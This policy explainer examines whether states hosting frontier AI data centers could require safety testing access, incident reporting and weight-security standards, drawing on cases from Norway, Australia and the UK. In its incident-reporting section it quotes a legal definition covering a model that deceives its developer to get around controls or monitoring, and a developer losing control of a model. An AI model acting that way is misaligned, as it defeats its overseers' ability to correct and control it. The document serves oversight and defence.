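# Conditioning hosted frontier compute on AI safety and governance requirements

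## What are host conditions on frontier AI data centers?

The most capable AI models run in very large data centers, some of which are outside the country where the model's developer has its headquarters. A host condition is a requirement that the government of the country where the data center is located (the host state) attaches to something the project needs, such as planning consent, a grid connection, an investment clearance or a tax incentive. The conditions discussed here would concern the AI, rather than matters like noise, water and power that conditions on buildings usually cover.

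Host conditions are three proposed requirements that a host state would attach to a frontier AI data center. Safety testing access would give a government body the right to test a model for dangerous capabilities or failures. Incident reporting would require a company to tell the host when a model or a site has caused serious harm, or nearly has. Security standards would set how well the site must protect its chips, and the models on them, against theft and sabotage. So far as public records show, no host state has yet attached a binding condition about the safety of frontier models to a data center. The conditions are aimed at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer's home state, where it has its headquarters, is usually the United States.

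### What the buildings contain

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data center if they run specialized AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings hold racks of servers, network links that let thousands of chips work on one job, and a great deal of cooling and electrical equipment. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), cites Bank of America research estimating that computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of capital spending. The other fifth goes to construction, cooling and electrical works, over which a host has the most influence.

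The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computers alone draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), well above the city of San Diego's average draw, and have the computing power of nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit for comparing sites.

The chips are used mainly for training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model, and the chips gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A big training run can occupy a huge number of chips for weeks or months. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer users' requests for as long as the developer offers it. The weights are stored as a file, so the developer can copy them to another site. A model trained in Texas can therefore run in a data center in Norway, and Norway may never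 have had any authority over its training.

It's hard to tell from outside what a data center is used for. As Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* points out, a facility can run many workloads at once or divide its capacity among several users. Size gives a rough indication. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call a 100 MW data center large but no longer big enough for frontier training, which suggests that a host with one mid-sized site probably has inference there rather than frontier training. A large AI data center also may not serve a frontier developer at all. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for around 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute (computing capacity), and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta for perhaps another 15 percent.

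### Who the parties are: the case of Narvik

A data center project involves a chain of companies, usually with the AI developer at the far end. A campus under construction near Narvik, in northern Norway, is a good example because its paperwork is public and the companies involved have changed several times.

| Role | What the party does | At Narvik |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Holds the site, often gets it zoned | Nordkraft and Aker companies gathered the rights |
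| Grid company | Allots electrical capacity | Nordkraft Industrinett |
| Builder | Designs and constructs the halls | Nscale |
| Chip owner | Buys the servers and rents them out | Nscale (likely) |
| Operator | Runs the building or its computers | Nordscale Operations AS |
| Tenant | Rents the capacity | Microsoft |
| Tenant's customer | Runs its models on the tenant's capacity | OpenAI, by its own account of its plans |

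Narvik kommune's zoning map for a data center in Bjerkvik, *Detaljregulering, Datasenter Bjerkvik*, carries dates from 2019 and 2020 and the name of Nordkraft Prosjekt AS, part of a Norwegian energy group. The council adopted the plan on April 29, 2021, according to later municipal papers, a year and a half before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, a subsidiary of the Norwegian industrial group Aker formed a joint venture with Nordkraft to take over rights to several sites, including this one, for power-hungry "green" industry (S&P Global, 2022).

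In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* presented the campus as the company's first data center initiative in Europe. Nscale, a British company that builds AI infrastructure, would design and build the site and own it equally with Aker. OpenAI would be only "an initial offtaker", meaning a buyer of capacity. Two months later, Microsoft signed a binding five-year contract for capacity there, worth about $6.2 billion based on figures from Aker (2025). In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had been in talks for capacity but never concluded an agreement with Nscale. However, an OpenAI spokesperson said in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* that the company would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway".

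Ownership of the Narvik site also changed in 2026. In March, Aker and Nscale folded their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. In July, Nscale and Nordkraft set up a new company to run the site, with Nscale holding 51 percent and Nordkraft 49 percent, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026).

The companies that dealt with the Norwegian authorities throughout were the local ones and Nscale. Papers at NVE, the Norwegian energy regulator, show that Nordkraft Industrinett allotted 130 MW of grid capacity to Aker Nscale, the joint venture. The minutes in Narvik kommune's *Detaljregulering for Kjølevannsanlegg Bjerkvik* (2026) record that the applicant's representative acted for Nscale at the municipality's July 2026 planning meeting about the site's cooling water.

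Suppose Norway had wanted OpenAI to accept model testing as a condition of using the Narvik site. In 2021 the company behind the zoning plan was an energy group's subsidiary with no frontier model to test. In 2025 the obvious companies to bind were Nscale and Aker, which build and finance infrastructure. By April 2026 OpenAI was no longer going to be the tenant, so a condition would have had to bind Nscale and then be passed on through two more contracts, from Nscale to Microsoft and from Microsoft to OpenAI. Lawyers can do this with a pass-through clause, by which a company that owes a duty to the host binds its own customer to the same duty. But the clause has to be planned before the contracts are signed, and at Narvik the zoning came four years before the first contract.

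Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term cloud contracts. But Epoch AI's list of the largest sites shows Meta as both owner and user of its Prometheus campus, so a condition on the owner there would apply directly to the developer. The same list shows SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2 and as one of its users, along with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

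### Where frontier compute stands

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of advanced AI computing clusters at nearly three quarters in May 2025, with 14 percent in China and under 5 percent in the European Union. Figures like these come from a dataset that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of existing cluster performance, and Epoch AI has since retired it. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

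Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer count from October 2026, used a different method based on customs records and reached a similar result. It reported that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for Europe, the Gulf, the rest of Asia and everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, put the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026 alone.

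All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. The Gulf matters more for its plans and its speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Their estimate does not account for delays from the war with Iran, whose military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates. Malaysia has large sites in and around Johor Bahru, while South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation when the Carnegie paper came out in June 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the sixty or so largest sites that Epoch AI was tracking in July. Epoch AI's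 *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The five largest frontier AI data centers now running are all in the United States, as are the five with the largest planned capacity. Microsoft's site in Narvik, Norway, should reach 92 MW of computing power by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, but that is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's power. Vattenfall, which will supply the electricity, expects operations at Narvik to begin only in 2027.

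The location of compute is also a poor guide to who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is abroad. Four of the five are hyperscalers in the ordinary sense, companies that rent out very large cloud data centers in many countries, while Meta builds mainly for itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more building abroad because limited grid capacity, permitting and local opposition are becoming bigger obstacles in the United States, and because many customers will want compute near them. If they are right, the hosts' share will matter more, but today a host is bargaining over a minor part of the compute a frontier developer uses.

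### Why govern AI through its hardware?

The idea of governing AI through data centers comes from compute governance, the study of how governments can steer AI through the hardware it needs. A developer needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and the owner may never know. Compute governance focuses on chips because they are physical objects with a location and an owner, and a chip that one customer is fully using is unavailable to others.

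Chips, at least in bulk, are comparatively easy to detect. Epoch AI's analysts tracked the Narvik campus by satellite. By July 2026, the first building's cooling looked complete, crews were still installing generators, and none of the halls seemed to be running. Analysts can also count chips roughly. They estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment or, when they know the number of chips and the server power per chip, by multiplying the two. They believe about 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Governments can also withhold chips, because very few firms supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

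Compute can still be hard to track, however. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. Epoch AI's estimate for all years through 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to 1.6 million. One suspected route passes through Malaysia, a host state. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Satellite images can show a data center's cooling units and generators, but not whose model is running there.

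Most host states control none of the chip supply, but they can withhold land, electricity and permission. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this gives them considerable leverage, because a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. They predict that countries providing the infrastructure will have "a substantial say over what safety evaluations are required", but acknowledge that a host does not automatically control the models trained on its soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the places where AI firms have their headquarters from the places where production happens under foreign ownership, and argue that neither connection alone gives a government control. By setting host conditions, a government tries to turn foreign-owned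 production on its territory into a source of control.

The main doubt about host conditions is whether sites for data centers are scarce enough to give a host country leverage. Developers have few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips, but a developer that dislikes Norway's terms can try Finland, Texas or Abu Dhabi. If Norway's officials believe it will, they may lose their leverage before they have asked for anything. When OpenAI paused its British data center plans in April 2026, it gave the regulatory environment as one reason, along with energy prices. A company that has already built would find it harder to leave because it can't take the buildings or the grid connection with it, though it could in principle take the chips, which are most of the cost.

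## What have host governments asked of AI data centers so far?

Host governments have mostly asked AI data centers to pay for their own electricity, save water and hire local people. Australia has gone furthest toward making requests about the AI itself. In March 2026 its government published its expectations for data centers. Nine days later it signed a memorandum in which Anthropic agreed to follow those expectations and to cooperate with Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

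### Australia's five Expectations

The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) came out on March 23. It covers new or expanded hyperscale sites, large AI computing centers and co-location sites, where an operator rents space to several customers. Small data centers that a company runs on its own premises are exempt. The five Expectations are:

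1. National interest. Operators should run their sites for the benefit of the Australian economy and local communities, with regard to national security and data sovereignty (Australian control over Australian data). They should protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions, and admit only people with a right to enter the buildings or the systems.
2. Energy. New sites shouldn't push up energy prices. They should bring new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, pay their share of grid costs, and help the grid at peak times by being flexible about when they draw power.
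3. Water. Sites should use efficient cooling and, where possible, water that isn't fit to drink. They should pay their share of pipes and treatment, and report openly how much they use.
4. Jobs. Operators should create well-paid jobs, fund apprenticeships and work with unions and training providers.
5. Research and local capability. Companies that provide compute on a large scale should let Australian start-ups, researchers and non-profits use some of it on favorable terms, and should base engineers and researchers in the country.

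The government doesn't ask for model testing or reports of AI incidents, so an operator could meet all five Expectations while hosting a model that nobody outside the developer had tested. The national interest Expectation comes closest to a security standard, since strict control over who enters a site would also help protect model weights from theft. But the government doesn't mention weights, set a level of protection or name anyone to check it.

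The fifth Expectation, which asks for cheap compute for start-ups, is still a useful precedent for a safety condition. Australia has already used its siting policy to influence how a company runs its business, on a matter unrelated to a building's noise, power or water.

Federal regulators will prioritize the proposals that match the Expectations most closely, so those proposals will move faster. Power-hungry proposals that match poorly will get no priority. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the framework creates no new legal obligations, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that it leaves implementation to future processes. W.Media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* (2026) nevertheless calls the result "a de facto filter" for new proposals. The strength of that filter depends on how long low-priority proposals have to wait, which the Expectations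 don't specify.

### The plan to make the Expectations mandatory

Australia's expectations for large AI data centers may not stay voluntary for long. On July 15 the prime minister announced that the country would turn them into a mandatory national framework. According to the law firm White & Case's note on the speech, *Australian AI update*, each large site would have to underwrite new power supply and add at least as much energy to the grid as it draws. On August 26 the National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the heads of the state and territory governments, backed the plan. *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) expects the standards to cover energy, water and land use, with legislation in early 2027.

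Mansour and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Clayton Utz, think governments will probably make compliance with these standards a precondition for a grid connection agreement. That would give the standards much more force than a place in a queue does. New South Wales has signaled that it will legislate for this, and the company that runs the state's transmission network already requires several of the proposed commitments before it connects a site. A data center that refused would get no power from the network, so this is a host condition in the full sense, although it concerns energy.

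White & Case also found that the prime minister had not settled whether the energy duty would fall on the company that builds the data center or the hyperscaler that rents it. The firm expects the two to divide it by contract. Australia can accept that for energy, because the grid gains the same power whichever company pays. Model testing is harder to assign by contract, since only the developer can properly give access to the model.

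In the August announcement, the governments mentioned conditions "associated with delivering AI training", which may cover more than buildings. Mansour and colleagues say it isn't clear what this phrase refers to. It could mean training models, but the announcement also promised support for skills and training, so it could just as well mean teaching people to use AI. Until there is a bill, the phrase is weak evidence that Australia plans to regulate what the chips are used for.

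The federal government had wanted the plan to require data centers to run only on renewables, but it dropped this demand at the request of Queensland and the Northern Territory, which own power stations. A federal government that wanted safety conditions might also have to bargain with its states and territories before negotiating with developers.

### What Anthropic agreed with Australia

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, and the Australian Government (2026) published the text the same day. It has one clause about safety cooperation and another about data centers.

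Clause 2.1 lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" between Anthropic and bodies that work on AI safety and security. Australia's AI Safety Institute is one of them, and the aim is a shared understanding of what new AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The clause has no main verb, so strictly speaking it doesn't commit anyone to do anything. It doesn't cover what Anthropic would show the institute, whether officials could run their own tests, or whether any of this would happen before a model's release.

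In the firmer clause 3.3, Anthropic supports the Expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them. This clause is in a different part of the memorandum, on productivity and economic impacts. No clause makes either commitment depend on the other, so Anthropic's position on data centers would not change if it stopped talking to the institute.

At the end, the two sides state that they don't intend the memorandum to have legal effect and that it gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The second disclaimer matters here because the Expectations offer preferential treatment. Anthropic would have to win priority with a proposal, which regulators would judge on energy, water and the other listed subjects. Those subjects don't include the company's record with the AI Safety Institute.

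Anthropic (2026) described the deal in stronger terms, saying it would share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It compared this with its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese safety institutes, where it says early access has helped governments form an independent view. In a joint evaluation, officials take part in testing a model, which a technical exchange does not require. On the Australian side, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) kept closer to the signed text, mentioning only Anthropic's intent to work with the institute "on understanding cutting-edge AI capabilities".

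Anthropic may have been describing what it expected to arrange next. In a ministerial briefing released in the Australian Government's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), officials wrote that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", and that more detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety, might follow. The institute was also still "being established" almost two months after the signing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which covers a separate agreement with the UK.

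The released papers also show that the data center clause was the government's idea, or at least one it pursued. About two weeks before the Expectations came out, a senior official wrote to Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognize them. An undated agenda for a technical meeting on AI safety includes reporting protocols for a crisis affecting public safety. So Australian officials raised both data center terms and something like incident reporting with the same company. The papers don't connect the two subjects, but officials blacked out a good deal before release, so this is only weak evidence that nobody considered linking them.

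Agreeing to the Expectations probably required little of Anthropic. According to the briefing, the company was building its own data centers only in the United States and bought space in other companies' sites elsewhere. Ayres and Charlton accordingly welcomed a commitment about "any future Australian operations".

Microsoft had more at stake when it signed a similar memorandum on April 23. When the Australian Government presented the deal, it noted that Microsoft had announced a plan in 2023 to expand from 20 Australian data center sites to 29. In the memorandum (Australian Government, 2026), Microsoft "commits to meeting" the Expectations. Its exchanges with the AI Safety Institute are to include "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities", which is more specific than anything in Anthropic's memorandum. But discussing methods does not give officials a model to test, and the memorandum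 carries the same disclaimers as Anthropic's.

### What the UK offers and asks

The UK started with offers to developers. An AI Growth Zone is an area that the government has chosen for very large data centers, and there are five so far. The UK Government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) is mostly a list of what developers will get:

- The government will reserve grid capacity for projects in the zones, and pass on capacity that other projects give up.
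- From April 2027, data centers in the zones will get a discount on electricity of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England.
- A national team of planning experts will help local authorities decide applications faster, and ministers can take over an application that gets stuck.

The government estimates that these measures could bring power to a site up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW data center up to £80 million a year. Public funds provide much of the benefit to local people. The government will spend up to an initial £5 million per zone on local AI adoption, and English councils will keep all the growth in business rates (a tax on commercial property) for 25 years. The policy paper contains hardly any duties for developers in return, and none that concern models.

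In October 2026, amid growing local opposition to data centers, the UK government began to ask for more. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests that all data centers are "encouraged" to meet and that "strategic" data centers must meet to qualify for extra government help. The government described this as "a clear offer" of faster delivery in return for responsible development (Woollacott, *Data Centre Covenant*, 2026).

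The first four tests resemble the Australian list. Data centers should cover the energy costs they create and make credible requests for grid capacity. Strategic data centers should agree with the local community on a Local Benefit Plan, a commitment to invest in things like transport and parks. New sites should be efficient and use little public water, and strategic ones should report their energy and water use every year. Developers should also pay for apprenticeships, favor British suppliers and help bring British AI hardware into use.

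The last test is about security and has four parts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog's close reading of the text. Data centers should give the National Health Service (NHS) and other public services secure and reliable access to compute, work with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, share "relevant information" with government, and take part in exercises on which essential services to prioritize. None of this concerns how a model behaves, unless the government one day reads "relevant information" very broadly. HM Treasury praises Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, in the Covenant's introduction, but the tests as Bot Mutiny lists them don't include cooperation with the institute.

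Opinions differ on how much force the Covenant has. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes it as voluntary, and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for missing a test. The title of *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, who coordinates campaigns against data centers in Scotland. Lawyers in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*, however, warn that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate developers' decisions.

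Compliance is voluntary, as Jones says. But Clark and colleagues note that a grid connection in Britain can take years to get, and a developer that needs power before 2030 has a strong reason to meet tests that could move it up the queue. The government has promised further criteria for "strategic" sites, a term it has not yet defined. Ministers could make model testing one of those criteria.

Two other British initiatives come closer to addressing incident reporting and model security, but neither is a siting condition on frontier AI. In a policy paper on resilience, the UK Government proposes that data centers report serious incidents. One trigger would be a significant impact on the network and information systems that keep the data center's service running. That might cover a model that disrupted the site's own network, but it would not cover one that helped a user plan an attack elsewhere.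 The UK Government's *Secure AI infrastructure* deals directly with protecting model weights where AI runs, but it is a call for information about threats, current defenses and promising ideas for research and pilots, and it imposes no requirements.

### Denmark, Ireland and the overall record

Some hosts have rationed electricity. Alexander reports that Denmark is moving data centers to the back of the queue for grid connections. In Ireland, where data centers used 23 percent of the country's electricity in 2025, long queues led to a temporary moratorium on new connections around Dublin. According to Paul Murphy, a member of the Irish parliament, operators responded by planning off-grid sites that run on gas turbines. Murphy says the energy regulator is now proposing cheaper gas for data centers that accept being cut off at busy times. Ireland's experience suggests that if a host restricts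 only grid connections, developers may generate their own power, at least where they can get gas.

In Norway, too, the public papers on the Narvik campus concern zoning, grid capacity and cooling water. The table below compares the four countries that have set general terms for data centers. A dash means that a country's measures include no known term on that subject.

| Host | Force | Energy | Water | Jobs | Local compute access | Data security | Model safety |
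|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Priority in federal assessments; mandatory energy, water and land-use standards planned for 2027 | New clean supply, share of grid costs | Efficient cooling, open reporting | Apprenticeships and training | Favorable terms for start-ups, researchers and non-profits | Protect sensitive data, restrict access | Exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, in non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft |
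| United Kingdom | Voluntary; faster grid access for strategic sites that comply | Cover costs created, credible capacity requests | Low use of public supplies, annual reports from strategic sites | Apprenticeships, British suppliers | Secure access for the NHS and public services | Work with cyber authorities, share information | – |
| Denmark | Rank in the grid queue | Data centers connect last | – | – | – | – | – |
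| Ireland | Temporary moratorium near Dublin; gas terms only proposed | Limits on new connections, interruptible gas | – | – | – | – | – |

Only Australia has an entry under model safety, and it is not legally binding. It comes from agreements with two companies, so a third developer could rent space in an Australian data center without having to deal with the AI Safety Institute at all.

Despite the dash in its entry, the United Kingdom has some access to frontier models through an agreement with a developer, which is separate from its terms for data centers. Anthropic says its arrangement with the British institute was already in place when it signed with Australia, and its account doesn't link that arrangement to a data center.

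## What would testing, reporting and security conditions require?

Anthropic's memorandum with Australia mentions "technical exchanges" but doesn't specify what officials may see or when. A binding condition would have to settle those details so that the company knows who must do what, and by when. Regulators and researchers have already worked out many of these details for other purposes, mostly for publicly released models, and a host could borrow their wording.

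### Safety testing access

What testers can find out depends on how much of the model the developer opens up to them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the options by depth. A host would have to choose from roughly four:

- The public product. Testers use the same interface as customers, after release. The safeguards stay on, so a refusal may hide an ability that the model has.
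- An unreleased model without safeguards. Testers still only send prompts and read answers, but the developer supplies a version that it hasn't trained to refuse, and switches off the filters around it. The results come closer to what a criminal could get from the model after breaking its safeguards.
- Fine-tuning. Testers train the model further on data of their own, which can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss. They may also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.
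- The full internals. Testers read and change the numbers inside the model as it runs. This can uncover dangerous behavior that prompting misses entirely.

A developer can give testers full access to a model's internals without handing over a copy of the weights, by keeping the weights on its own servers and providing a controlled interface. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a bill that US Senator Mark Warner announced in July 2026 would go further and require developers to give the National Security Agency the weights and the software needed to run them. The bill is unlikely to pass this session.

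Deeper access allows better tests but makes a leak more harmful to the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers could work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities, and that a malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. A developer will probably worry more about this when the tester is a foreign government. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the stakes, with prompts alone for a minor update, fine-tuning for a big jump in ability, and full access to the model's internals for cases such as a release that depends on the result. A host could write this scale into a condition.

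Government testers already get a good deal of access without any host condition. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that every major American frontier lab has agreed to voluntary pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. According to an HPCwire story reposted by PixelMind AI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, though this is a weak source for an important detail.

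Time for testing can be scarce. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues found that Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they think testers with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer testing period can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, testers may examine a different version from the one customers get.

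A condition also has to specify when the model is tested. There is no model to test before training, but a host could ask for tests of checkpoints, the intermediate versions a developer saves during training. According to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign it run their own lighter evaluations at chosen points, for example after a set amount of computing. The full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market.

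A developer's own staff may use a model before it is released. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves, so officials don't need access to the model.

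American testing is tied to release. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before release, and Warner's bill would require access at least 21 days before. Release is a poor point for a host state to require testing, because a developer can offer a model to the host's citizens without running it in the host's territory. The host could instead require a test before the developer first loads the model onto the site's chips.

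Finally, the host has to decide what happens when a model does badly in testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for compulsory federal testing in the United States. Under that proposal, the government could not block a release, and if officials missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that this rule would constrain developers least when testers are busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic proposed eight days later that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

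### Incident reporting

Khan says a reporting duty needs a threshold for what must be reported, a deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. The threshold is the hardest to write. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

New York's definition shows how much can depend on a few words. Under the RAISE Act, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

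- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act defines such a risk by its potential to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
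- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights out of a data center without hurting anyone, the theft alone would not be reportable. If the thieves later used the model to injure someone in another country, the developer might never learn of the connection. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill covered theft of weights without injury if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that provision. This is a serious gap for a host state, because theft of weights is the AI incident most likely to happen inside a data center.

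The EU Code defines serious incidents more broadly. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, they include major cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of weights, as well as deaths, severe harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those of New York and California's SB 53. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also describes the Code's deadlines, and the New York and California deadlines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

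| Rule | Usual deadline | Most urgent cases | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if death is imminent | The company discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |

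The last column matters because a company could gain time by investigating slowly if the clock started only once it had determined that an incident occurred. New York avoids this by also counting from the point of reasonable belief.

Vague reporting duties let the company decide whether to report, though it has the most to lose from doing so. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. That judgment may have been right, but no government had a chance to check it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the industry has no shared vocabulary for events such as theft of weights, tampering with checkpoints or sabotage of a training run. A host that wants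 these events reported will have to define each of them itself.

A host needn't design its own reporting forms, though. The European Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's way to limit duplicate reporting. If the state regulator designates a federal reporting rule as at least equivalent, a developer can follow that rule and send New York a copy. A host could likewise accept copies of reports that a developer files in California or the EU, provided the rules there cover the incidents the host cares about.

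### Security levels and standards

The usual scale for rating how well model weights are protected comes from the research organization RAND (2024). It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security, access logs |
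| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, restricted and logged visits, weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
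| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on model weights being large. If a device capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte, and frontier models can take up several terabytes. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

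The experts also disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. It presents the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance regime. A host that wrote only "SL4" into a permit would therefore risk a dispute about what the operator had promised. It would do better to name the attackers, list the measures and appoint someone to check them.

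RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government trying to steal weights in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. Developers may reasonably ask whether a host that demands strong security is itself one of the attackers they must guard against. Even an honest inspector poses some risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of developers' research secrets, notes that some of these secrets could escape through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

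No finished standard yet exists for a host to adopt. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards in February 2026 and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. For example, many of them assume that a defender can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a site, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips at very high speed, with no natural point for inspection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of over 50 participants from AI labs, data center operators and chip suppliers that is developing a standard for SL5.

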